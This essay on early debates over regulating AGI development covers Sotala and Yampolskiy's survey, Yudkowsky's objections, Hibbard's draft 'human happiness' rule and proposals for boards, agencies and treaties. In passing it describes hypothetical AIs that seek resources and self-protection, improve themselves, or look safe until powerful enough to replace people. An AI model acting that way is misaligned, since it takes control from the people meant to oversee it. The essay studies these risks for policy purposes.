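# Should AGI safety researchers support formal regulation, and which kind would reduce the risk?

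## What was the question about regulation in the early 2010s?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across most kinds of intellectual task, including new ones, unlike "narrow" AI, which does well only in particular domains such as chess. Nobody had built an AGI in the early 2010s, but a few researchers were working on how to prevent a catastrophe if somebody did, some by technical means and some by political ones. They disagreed about whether governments should regulate its development. Formal regulation here means binding rules that a public authority makes and enforces with penalties, as opposed to norms, pledges and peer pressure.

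The most thorough survey of that disagreement is by Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It first came out as a technical report, which Sotala announced on his website in July 2013 (Sotala 2013, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*), and a journal version dated 2015 followed.

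### Why AGI might be catastrophic

The journal version of *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) calls a risk catastrophic if it could do serious damage to human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, and existential if it threatens human extinction. It describes a gradual and a sudden way in which AGI might become that dangerous. In the gradual one, AGIs take over jobs because they are cheaper and better at them, more and more decisions pass to them, and replacing them becomes harder each year, whether or not they stay obedient. The sudden one could happen through hardware or software. Cheap hardware might allow somebody to run millions of copies of an AGI as soon as the software exists, or AGIs might design faster computers and then use those to design even faster ones. An AGI might also repeatedly improve its own software until it becomes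 a superintelligence, which is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field.

A capable system with a badly chosen goal could harm people without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and a longer existence, so the system would tend to acquire resources and protect itself, at people's expense if necessary. Choosing a good goal is also difficult. A machine instructed to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply.

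Sotala and Yampolskiy then add that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, must either be safe from the start or lack the means to do considerable harm. They think people often forget that making only some AGIs safe is not enough. Even if one careful team solves the whole technical problem, a careless team elsewhere can still release an AGI that does harm. Confining an AGI to an isolated computer, one of the technical proposals of the time, protects the world only from the AGIs of teams that do it. Some researchers hoped that the first safe AGI would be powerful enough to police the rest. Regulation was the more ordinary proposal for dealing with teams that didn't take precautions themselves.

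### A small field and a sceptical mainstream

There is no good count of the people then working on the problem, but the size of their literature gives some idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented the technical report as a summary of the existing work on AGI risk. It was 60 pages long and had a little over 250 references, many of them to philosophy, economics and computer science that was not about AGI risk.

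Most AI researchers thought the subject was remote. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including mainstream researchers such as Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

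*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's co-chairs, played down the parallel with the biologists' 1975 meeting. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research, after a rapid run of discoveries, whereas AI had made steady progress that its researchers found somewhat disappointing. The subgroup on long-term concerns suggested outreach to explain how unlikely the radical outcomes were. Still, the panel saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion". A separate subgroup took up legal questions, such as liability for the costly and unforeseen behaviour of autonomous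 systems, which is a real problem but much less serious than human extinction.

The panel's scepticism is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but weaker evidence about AGI itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, and that forecasters who look decades ahead never get the quick feedback that builds reliable judgement. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the panel had felt "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, too alarmist. By his account, a good fraction of AI researchers changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

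No country had a law aimed at preventing an AI catastrophe, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expected none soon, given the views of mainstream academics. Existing calls for AI regulation concerned applications such as high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought rules for such applications would probably not lead to rules for basic AGI research. Safety researchers therefore had no bill to support or oppose, and were debating what to ask for if a government ever became willing to listen.

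### The options

Some respectable thinkers defended doing nothing about AGI risk. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, this makes sense only for someone who is confident of at least one of four claims: that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that very little useful work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. They found none of these claims secure. They compared AGI with asteroid impacts. Even a high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years gives a chance of less than 0.1% in the next century, and scientists still think the danger worth studying. AGI seemed considerably more likely to arrive in that time. The comparison is a good argument for research but a much weaker one for legislation, which costs more than a research programme and can go wrong in more ways.

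A second possibility was informal pressure, which meant persuading developers and letting colleagues judge whether a project was taking enough care. Yudkowsky (2001), a co-founder of the organisation that became MIRI, called such pressures "strongly preferable to formal requirements" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment of AGI safety. Others proposed formal requirements, ranging from review boards for research to an international treaty.

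Relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology, went further. The computer scientist Bill Joy suggested in *Wired* in 2000 that this might be necessary for at least some aspects of AGI research, along with parts of nanotechnology and genetics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepted only a "fine-grained" version, which would ban certain dangerous aspects of a technology but allow general work on it. Kurzweil's version is hard to tell apart from regulation, since a ban on one line of research is a binding rule. Sotala and Yampolskiy dismissed the broad version as unworkable. They knew of no case in which humanity had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology.

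Selective support means speeding up the safe version of a technology instead of restraining the dangerous one. Yudkowsky favoured it partly because a ban or a regulation does nothing until its supporters have enough political power to pass it, while even the first person to fund safety research helps a little.

A related idea was called differential intellectual progress. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's definition of it as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress". For AI, this means understanding of safety should advance faster than the ability to build powerful systems, so that the first superhuman AI is safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier written about differential *technological* progress, which explicitly included slowing dangerous technologies as well as accelerating beneficial ones.

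People who share the aim of differential progress, which is to advance safety work faster than risky work, can still disagree about regulation. A government grant could speed up safety research, or a review board could hold back risky projects. It is also hard to tell which work makes AGI safer and which makes it more dangerous. Better communication networks might increase the danger by putting more machines within an AGI's reach, or they might be more resilient to attack. AGI research itself is just as hard to classify. Perhaps it should wait until somebody knows which designs are safe, or perhaps it should go ahead early, while computers are still weak enough to keep progress slow.

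### The survey's verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals concern what institutions and the public should do. External constraints, such as confinement, restrict an AGI from the outside. Internal constraints are features of the AGI's design, above all its goals. The societal proposals fall under five headings: do nothing, integrate AGIs into society through law and economics, regulate research, enhance human capabilities so that people can keep up, and relinquish the technology.

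Sotala and Yampolskiy's heading "Regulate research" covers review boards and international surveillance, but also encouragement for safety research and differential technological progress. It even includes two opponents of regulation: the legal scholar John McGinnis, who wanted governments to fund safe AGI instead, and the AGI developer Ben Goertzel, who preferred open-source development. At the end of this part, Sotala and Yampolskiy describe themselves as "generally supportive of regulation, though the most effective regulatory approach remains unclear". Because the heading is so broad, a reader could take this to mean only that governments should do something. They are firmer in their conclusion, where they support calls to regulate AGI development, while admitting that practical hurdles might make it infeasible. But they think regulation could only "somewhat reduce" the risk, and their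 "primary solution" is more funding for research into safe AGI.

The reasoning behind the verdict takes up only a few lines. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Regulating AGI would be very hard. Among other things, it would need worldwide cooperation, and nobody has a clear test for what counts as dangerous AGI research.
2. States have nevertheless brought many other technologies under international regulation, so difficulty alone does not show that the attempt must fail.
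3. An arms race to build AGI is among the worst possible outcomes, and worth avoiding if at all possible.
4. Researchers should therefore support regulation, even though the best form of it is unknown.

The second step shows only that regulation might work, and the third that the stakes are high enough to make a modest chance worth taking. That is a reasonable way to argue, but it needs two further premises that Sotala and Yampolskiy leave unstated. The first is that regulation makes a race less likely or less dangerous. The second is that a failed attempt would not leave the world much worse off than no attempt, because otherwise a small chance of success would not justify a large chance of failure. They had noted that limits on AGI research in one country might give others a reason to hurry, so neither premise is safe to assume for every kind of rule. A review board in a single country,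 for example, could affect a race differently from a treaty with inspections.

### Whether to regulate, and how

The verdict therefore answers whether to favour regulation at all, but leaves open which *instrument* to favour. An instrument is a particular kind of rule, such as a duty to disclose safety tests, a licence, liability for harm, or a limit on computing power. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Regulation and AI risk* defines the debate by both questions and notes that several advocates of regulation had been vague on the details.

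In a mailing-list exchange ten years before the survey, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued for AI regulation without claiming any particular knowledge of how to regulate. Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for anyone who called for regulation: "Name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the odds of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said nobody had ever managed it. Hibbard took up the challenge in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) and sketched a rule, but he said first that his case did not depend on it. He favoured regulation because he thought unregulated AI was very likely to be unsafe. Three days earlier, he had called regulation the best of a set of bad alternatives, since he considered prohibition impossible and an unregulated outcome almost certainly unsafe.

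Hibbard's position is coherent, because people can have good grounds for thinking that a danger needs public control before they know what form the control should take, and there is useful work to do in the meantime. Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a similar approach in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid overregulation in the short term and to build the capacity to regulate competently in case the need becomes clear.

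But Yudkowsky's challenge also has force, because a legislature has to enact a particular rule, and that rule may be a bad one. Anyone who supports regulation without naming a specific rule is trusting the political process to find one that helps, or at least does little damage. Hibbard was willing to trust it, provided that the public pressed hard enough for safety and experts refined the details. Yudkowsky was not, because he expected a legislature to adopt whichever rules sounded most plausible to people who misunderstood the problem.

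## Why did the first AGI safety organisation reject regulation?

Yudkowsky's distrust of legislatures goes back to the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence published in June 2001. The institute, later renamed MIRI, was the first organisation devoted to AGI safety, and at the time it also meant to build an AGI itself. "Friendly AI" was its term for an AI that reliably benefits people and doesn't harm them, even after becoming far more intelligent than they are. The chapter marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus and selective support with a plus.

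### Why delay looked dangerous

Yudkowsky thought people reason badly about extinction because they find every risk of it equally unacceptable. Someone who thinks this way might reject a plan with a 20% risk of extinction in favour of one with a 5% chance of no risk and a 95% chance of a 90% risk. The second plan's overall risk is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9), more than four times as high. Yudkowsky wanted to compare policies by the risk each one leaves, and he believed that most ways of slowing AI down would increase it.

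Yudkowsky's reason was the growth of computing power. Nobody knew how much computation an AGI would need, but cleverer designers could probably manage with less, so less clever designers could succeed as computers got faster. Faster computers would not make it easier to give an AGI good goals, because that depends on understanding and design. Each year of delay would therefore increase the number of people who could build an AGI without knowing how to make it safe, and with enough computing power somebody might build one by accident. He concluded that the best time for Friendly AI was shortly after computers first became fast enough for AI.

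This argument includes the effect of a delay on computing power but omits its effect on safety research. Yudkowsky himself expected to improve his theory "with time and experience". A delay helps if safety research advances quickly enough in the meantime. A rule that slows only the most reckless projects might help even if research advances slowly.

### What a committee would enforce

Yudkowsky expected Congress, or a committee of experts, to write rules that sounded plausible but rested on what he considered a mistake about AI. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory design feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Such proposals assume that an AI naturally wants to dominate people and that its designers must hold it back. He thought an AI would have no such desire unless somebody put it there, and that no restraint would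 keep people safe once an AI stopped wanting to be Friendly. In his own design, the AI treated its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence that might be mistaken, so that it could correct their errors. A legislator worried about rebellion would see this as a loophole, and the law might forbid the feature that made the system safe.

He also feared that if any theory became official, even his own, scientists would stop competing over ideas and start competing for political influence.

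He thought review boards of distinguished scientists were no better. He conceded that a board could do some good if it understood safety better than at least one of the leading projects, even if it understood safety no better than the average researcher. But it would impose its ideas on all the other projects too. If there were five leading projects and the board understood safety better than only one of them, it would improve that project but might damage the other four.

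But if any of the five projects could cause a catastrophe alone, the worst one matters most, and a board that improves it might be worth some harm to the rest. A board can also refuse permission without imposing any design, and it takes less insight to judge that a team has failed to show its system is safe than to design a safe one.

Yudkowsky trusted a kind of natural selection rather than a board. He thought the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get safety right. This is in tension with his argument about computing power, which implies that less capable people catch up as computers improve. AI has since advanced largely through enormous increases in computation, the conditions under which he expected this protection to weaken.

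His argument about outlawing AI is stronger. If AI research became illegal, or merely disreputable, the most advanced project would be more likely to belong to a rogue state or a fringe group that cared less about safety. A ban would also drive projects out of public view and stop academics from spreading what they knew about Friendly AI. These are mainly problems with bans, though. A rule wouldn't put a less careful project ahead if serious laboratories could obey it without losing their lead.

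### Joy's call for relinquishment

The chapter's section on relinquishment is a reply to Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, whereas small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. The products could also copy themselves, so an accident could spread. Joy thought defensive shields would come too late or be about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. The only realistic alternative he saw was relinquishment, which he wanted to achieve by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

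Joy considered enforcement and called verification "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one". He took some hope from the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Verification becomes harder the more the forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and he admitted that the new technologies were far more commercial than nuclear weapons had been in 1945. He therefore expected verification to require inspection on an unprecedented scale, online and at physical sites, along with new protection for trade secrets. Scientists would also have to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. These measures would reduce privacy, and he expected people to resist them.

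Yudkowsky answered that there was no "we" who could relinquish anything. He argued that a ban on a technology such as human cloning can succeed by keeping the practice rare, but a ban on AI fails if anyone anywhere succeeds in building it. Even if the United States and most other countries outlawed AI, computers would keep improving, and AI would come within reach of uncooperative states, then of factions, and finally of one person in a basement. He wanted those who advocated stopping the progress of computers to abolish nuclear weapons first, as a test case, since nuclear weapons have few or no civilian uses.

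On this view, a ban can delay AGI by a few years at most, and somebody who ignores the ban will build it first. That is a good argument against expecting a permanent halt. Whether a few years' delay is still worth it depends on how far behind the uncooperative groups are and what everyone else does with the time, and Yudkowsky discussed neither in any detail. He didn't address Joy's proposals for inspection either. Nine years later, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, still argued that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. MIRI has since come to support such a treaty.

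The remaining option was selective support, which the institute practised by starting its own Friendly AI project, urging other projects to take up the idea and circulating its theory. This approach can persuade only people who are willing to listen, so it does little to change what a careless team does.

### A rule that is checkable and effective

The chapter's most durable argument is that a court could not verify some of the things Yudkowsky thought would determine how AI turned out. He compared AI with nanotechnology, for which the Foresight Institute had published safety guidelines. One guideline recommended that a self-replicating device encrypt its own blueprint, so that a copying error would turn the blueprint into nonsense. An inspector can check for this fairly easily, and could check for some features of a Friendly AI design with more difficulty. But nobody could establish in court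 that the programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their moral reasons to the AI.

His analogy was a law requiring programmers to write modular code, divided into parts that people can understand and change separately. Programmers who understand the idea will try to follow it anyway, and the law can only force the rest to write code that looks modular. He noted that the makers of many AI systems had already advertised a superficial likeness to the human brain.

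He concluded that nobody could write a law for which obedience was both "objectively verifiable in court" and enough to guarantee a Friendly AI. This implies a two-part test that is useful beyond his own theory. A rule is *checkable* if an outsider can establish whether a developer has obeyed it, and *effective* if obeying it lowers the risk it is aimed at. For example, a rule to build only safe AGI would be very effective, but nobody can check it. A requirement to register AGI projects with the government is easy to check, but by itself it may change nothing about the AGI.

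Yudkowsky's version was stricter because he asked for a guarantee. A rule that cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15% would fail his test, although very few policies could do as much good. Selective support would fail too, because no amount of money or persuasion can guarantee a Friendly AI. The demand is also hard to reconcile with his own advice to compare risks instead of hoping to avoid them all.

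If an AGI with almost the right goals is about as deadly as one with the wrong goals, a law that gets designers only most of the way to the right goals achieves little. That is a reason to require a law to get them all the way, but it applies only to laws that prescribe the AGI's goals, not to laws about who may build an AGI or what developers must disclose. Yudkowsky seems to have relaxed this standard anyway, because his challenge to Hibbard in 2003 was only to name an enforceable rule that would improve the chances of a safe outcome.

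### The exchange with Hibbard

That exchange began on 9 May 2003 with *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003), which rejected the idea that bright researchers would keep AI safe, because researchers would not make the decisions. Hibbard argued that the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing billions of dollars, and that the owners of those computers would choose the AIs' values. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement working through elected government could make the owners choose differently, as such movements had with cars, household chemicals and pollution. He added that AGI researchers might resist regulation as interference with their work. The institute was open to that suspicion, since any regulator would have had power over its project.

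In his reply of 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the problem was that somebody might do it by accident. He argued that an owner who built an AI to make money would lose control of it through lack of understanding, and so would not end up as a rich tyrant. He therefore thought it pointless to fight over which values to give an AI until somebody knew how to give it any. He added that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject deeply enough to have written the guidelines themselves. He was talking only about AIs capable of rapid self-improvement, and was prepared to leave other socially powerful software to ordinary politics.

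Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and any explosive growth, which would leave the public time to react. On 11 May 2003 he pointed out that government employees already regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. In a longer message on 26 May, he put the burden of proof on designers, who would have to satisfy the inspectors. He answered the argument about outlaws by saying that having to hide its computers and experts would slow an illegal project, while lawful projects could draw on the resources of large companies and the state. However, he agreed that regulation would be counterproductive in 2003, when no project was anywhere near real intelligence.

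Three days later, Hibbard proposed a draft rule with a speed threshold, N, counted in mathematical operations per second. Any learning machine that reached it would have to start with "human happiness" as its only reinforcement value, the signal that a learning system tries to increase. Experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and its output would serve as the signal. Hibbard guessed that N might be about 10<sup>15</sup>, which he hoped was high enough to exclude ordinary software and low enough to cover any machine much more intelligent than a person. People could apply for exemptions for harmless applications above the threshold, subject to inspection.

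He described a strict and a milder way of enforcing this. Under the strict version, a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project would be the only lawful developer, and the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the review of its designs. Because few factories make chips, the government could require every powerful chip to be built to detect when it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem, and to shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Alternatively, it could allow only certified computing centres to buy such chips. The police would cultivate informers among AI experts. International treaties would forbid military use of the largest learning machines and set up a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The milder version would keep most of these measures but also license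 private projects, with government inspectors embedded in their design teams.

### How the draft holds up

In 2001 Yudkowsky put the speed of a single chip at about a billion operations per second, so reaching Hibbard's threshold would have taken roughly a million chips. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip announced in 2024, performs about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That is about twice the limit that Hibbard meant for machines beyond human intelligence. In the more precise 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use for simulations, the same chip performs about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, or 4% of the limit. The draft doesn't specify which kind of operation counts, so it is unclear whether the law would cover a single B200 or only clusters of 25 or more.

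The limits on individual chips are even more outdated. Hibbard wanted the special controls to begin at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N, which is 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second, and he thought 10<sup>12</sup> would be plenty for anything people needed near at hand. The PlayStation 5, a 2020 games console, performs about 10<sup>13</sup>, so an agency applying the draft would have to certify the people who buy one. Hibbard knew that such numbers might not hold, and he listed a project that reached human-level intelligence with only 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second among the surprises that might upset his plan. Later compute thresholds mostly use the total computation needed to train a model instead of the speed of the machine.

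The table applies the two-part test to each clause, with "effective" in the weaker sense of lowering the risk.

| Clause of the draft | Checkable? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for learning machines | Yes, once the law defines an operation and says where one machine ends and another begins | Not alone, since it only decides which machines the other clauses cover |
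| "Human happiness" as the only initial value | Partly. Inspectors can examine the signal used in training, but it is much harder to tell what the finished system is pursuing | Probably not, and it might raise the risk by making every project use the same bad goal |
| Chips that detect large clusters, and restricted sales | Largely, because few factories make the chips, though owners may tamper with them | Plausibly, against secret projects. It does nothing to make lawful ones safe |
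| A government monopoly, or licensed projects with embedded inspectors | Yes, as to who holds a licence and whether the inspectors have access | Only as far as the inspectors apply a sound standard |
| Treaties and a body like the IAEA | Partly. Large facilities are hard to hide, but the purpose of a computation is easier to disguise | Plausibly, if the main military powers join |

The happiness clause is the rule's most serious flaw. According to Hibbard's message of 30 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy the rule by drugging people into bliss, or by filling the world with microscopic mannequins that displayed happy expressions. The system would appear to work until it became powerful enough to replace people, so tests on a weaker version would not reveal the problem.

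Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would build a model of the world in which human happiness went together with family, freedom, health and meaningful work. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice pleased him, but that he had never been tempted to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. This doesn't answer the objection, because a good model of the world would include both what makes people happy and the fact that mannequins produce a higher score, and the draft requires the machine to pursue the score when the two conflict. Hibbard had a stronger argument when he complained that the institute's own guidelines used words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, which left every developer free to interpret them.

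Yudkowsky thought the draft confirmed his prediction about legislatures. In a message of 29 May 2003, he described Congress as incapable of understanding how little it knows, and cited Hibbard's rule as an example of the fatal errors that would follow. He had a point, because a well-meaning scientist had taken up the challenge and produced a requirement that sounds humane, that officials could at least partly enforce, and that might well have been lethal.

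But most of the draft would still work without that clause. Restricting chips, licensing projects and inspecting large facilities don't depend on any theory of what an AGI should want. These measures alone could reduce the number of projects and give the remaining ones more time. Chip controls could also weaken Yudkowsky's main argument against delay, which assumed that computing power would keep spreading whatever governments did. If governments can control who assembles large numbers of chips, there is less reason to hurry.

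### The softer position of 2008

Hibbard kept asking about enforcement. In a message headed *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the institute intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react. If not, he wanted to know how anyone would enforce its design other than through government.

Yudkowsky (2008) partly answered this question in a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need everybody, because one small group of defectors can defeat them. Others need a majority, for instance of a legislature or of the world's countries. The rest are local, meaning one group with enough talent and money can carry them out alone. Speeding up a good technology is usually a local strategy, slowing down a bad one needs a majority, and stopping a bad one altogether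 tends to need everybody. Yudkowsky regarded stopping one altogether as impossible. He thought majority strategies sometimes work for people who can give them decades, but that raising a hundred million dollars was still vastly easier than changing world politics.

Legislation could help in this scheme if no single AI can do catastrophic damage and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from the unfriendly minority. A law might then, he wrote, require researchers to publish their strategies for making AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs cause harm. It would not prevent every mistake, but it might make most AIs Friendly, which might be enough to protect people.

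This is a clear retreat from the demand for a guarantee. The two laws he mentioned are also much easier to check than a required design, since a court can establish whether a developer published a plan or caused an injury. Neither law requires a legislature to choose the correct theory of Friendliness.

But Yudkowsky thought the world probably wasn't like that. He expected sharp jumps in intelligence, after which the first AI to cross some critical threshold would determine the outcome for everyone. A law that made nine projects out of ten safe would do little good if the tenth crossed the threshold first. He therefore planned for a single group having to build the first AI and get it right, though he was prepared to switch to the majority strategy if the jumps didn't come. By 2008 he opposed regulation less because he thought Congress was incompetent than because he expected AI to improve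 suddenly.

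## What did the early supporters of regulation propose?

Hibbard's draft rule specified the goals an AGI must have, and this was its most dangerous clause. Most other early supporters of regulation proposed an agency, a board or a treaty organisation, and trusted its experts to decide later what to allow, without specifying the machine's design themselves.

### Agencies and surveillance

James Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, made one of the first proposals in 2001. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise it, governments should regulate AGI as they had regulated earlier technologies, through national agencies and cooperation between countries. Hughes developed the international part of the proposal in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), a reply to Joy that also covered biotechnology and nanotechnology.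 He agreed with Joy about the danger but thought governments would never give up such useful technologies. He also argued that a country that did would lose the ability to develop defences against countries that cheated.

Under this scheme, national and transnational agencies would monitor dangerous research and check that each country enforced the agreed rules. A country that refused would face penalties ranging from economic sanctions to military force. Researchers in some fields would have to submit papers for review and redaction before publication. Companies that profited from the risky technologies would pay a special tax to fund safer designs.

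Hughes knew that the scheme fitted AI badly. Nuclear inspectors have buildings to visit, but he considered the idea of a "facility" completely irrelevant to AI research. He suggested that the groups that fight computer viruses could work with police and cyberwarfare agencies to watch the world's networks for "self-willed" software. That makes some sense if a mind might emerge unplanned from the complexity of the internet, which he thought possible. But it does little about a team still designing an AGI, because the watchers could detect the system only once it was running. He also didn't say what signs they should look for. His assumption about facilities is now outdated too, since developers train the most capable models in very large data centres.

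### Boards with the power to refuse

According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner proposed in 2004 that the United States require a federal catastrophic-risk board to review scientific projects in dangerous fields before they began. The board would forbid any project it found posed an undue risk to human survival.

The difficulty is deciding which risks are "undue". Hughes recounts that the Manhattan Project physicists faced a similar question after Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton suggested that it would be better to lose the war to the Nazis than to accept a three-in-a-million risk. Before the first test, the physicists established that the atmosphere could not ignite. Nobody could do a comparable calculation for an AGI project, so Posner's board would have had to choose a limit and then guess whether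 a project exceeded it. Posner thought dedicated work on AGI risk could wait, and that people should gather more information for the time being.

Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) proposed a review board specifically for AI research in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which was circulating by 2012. They modeled it on the institutional review boards that have overseen university research in medicine and the social sciences since the 1970s. Experts in AI, trained in the ethical questions that advanced AI raises, would read every research proposal and decide whether it was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Narrow projects could go ahead. The board would restrict the others, with measures ranging from supervision and funding limits to a partial or complete ban. It would encourage safety research unless the research itself was too dangerous.

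Yampolskiy and Fox admitted that the existing boards had critics and little formal power, but thought they had still changed how scientists ran experiments. Medical boards mainly protect study participants, who can refuse to take part, and they can draw on many earlier studies. But an AGI project would endanger people who had never heard of it, and no earlier AGI existed to learn from. University boards also have no authority over a private company unless a law or a funder grants it, and Yampolskiy and Fox didn't say who would.

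The rest of the paper suggests that the board's job would be even harder. Yampolskiy and Fox, like Yudkowsky, trusted safe goals rather than restraints, and they admitted that nobody could yet prove that a self-improving system would keep its goals. A board could therefore refuse a project or limit its budget, but it couldn't tell the team which design would be safe.

### A treaty for emerging technologies

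Grant Wilson, a law graduate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, outlined an international treaty in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI so far. The treaty would cover AI, bioengineering and nanotechnology together. Wilson expected the three to overlap, and he wanted governments to be able to add new technologies without negotiating another treaty each time. Every country would have to join, because researchers could otherwise move to one that hadn't joined. Wilson's example was Richard Seed, a physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

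The treaty rests on a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a serious hazard even when the science is uncertain. The United Nations climate convention contains a weak form, under which countries should not use uncertainty as a reason for delay. Wilson wanted uncertainty to create a duty to act. An international body of experts would decide from the available data whether there were "reasonable grounds for concern" that a technology's risk exceeded an acceptable level (the 2013 survey quotes the phrase as a "reasonable level of concern"). If the body found such grounds, every member state would have to regulate the technology, or even prohibit it until scientists understood the risk better. Anyone who wanted to continue would have to rebut the concern.

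Wilson modelled the expert body on the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could require permits, ban a technology and punish violators even if they had done no harm. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of civil society, and it would have to consider public opinion about which risks were acceptable. Member states could overrule it by a majority or two-thirds vote, so no single country could exempt itself. In a popular version in *Emerging Technologies*, Wilson (2012) wrote more loosely that countries would want "veto power". If that meant a veto for each country, the one with the most advanced AI programme could block any measure aimed at it.

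Wilson suggested that when nobody can estimate a risk, experts could identify the steps needed to prevent the worst outcome, and states would have to take them if the cost was modest. His example for AI was an approved failsafe in any superintelligent system with direct or indirect control over weapons. This is the most specific safety measure he offered for AI. It assumes that somebody can build a failsafe that a superintelligence cannot defeat, but Yampolskiy and Fox thought such restraints would fail.

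The treaty would also regulate scientists directly. Each country would set up ethical oversight organisations like the bar associations that American lawyers have to join. Scientists would train in the catastrophic risks of their field and follow a code of conduct, and they would have to report colleagues or superiors who broke it. The same rules would cover public and private projects.

Wilson distrusted scientists as judges of their own work, and his main evidence was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A few critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They sued in several countries, but judges rejected their claims, often without a full hearing of the science. Wilson therefore wanted national "science courts" or an international court, with scientifically literate judges who had to consider minority opinions even when nobody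 could test them. A drawback of his proposal is that such a court might have stopped the collider, which has since run without harming the planet.

The experts would set a danger threshold for laboratories. Any laboratory above it would have to register internationally, give notice of certain activities and open its records to inspectors. Governments would limit the number of these laboratories to what officials could oversee, and would pay for serious damage caused by any they had failed to regulate properly. The experts would also choose which technologies had to be registered and tracked. Another committee would weigh the dangers of publishing sensitive research against the benefits. It could make scientists remove details from a paper but could not suppress the whole paper.

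Much of this detail comes from biology. Wilson thought bioengineering was the only one of the three technologies that already posed a catastrophic risk. He named the machines to license and the containment standard for the most dangerous pathogens. He gave no comparable list for AI, which he considered still far from dangerous.

### One project under both schemes

Suppose a university team in 2013 wants to build a program that learns to play video games from only the screen image and the score, using the same learning method for every game. This project is realistic, since DeepMind, a London company, published a system of this kind for seven Atari games that December.

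The team first sends its proposal to a review board of the kind that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted, whose examples of harmless narrow AI were mail sorting and spellchecking. The team's program might be less narrow than those, even though it only plays games. Nobody will program it for any particular game, and a method that can learn many games might one day learn many other things.

A definition of AGI doesn't help the board much, because definitions such as MIRI's (2014) describe a finished machine, and the board has to judge a plan. The game player would not meet that definition, but neither would any project before the one that succeeded. If the board restricts everything that might contribute to AGI, it will have to cover much of machine learning and perhaps the design of faster chips. The team can avoid a restriction on projects that openly aim to build an AGI by describing its work as a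 study of games.

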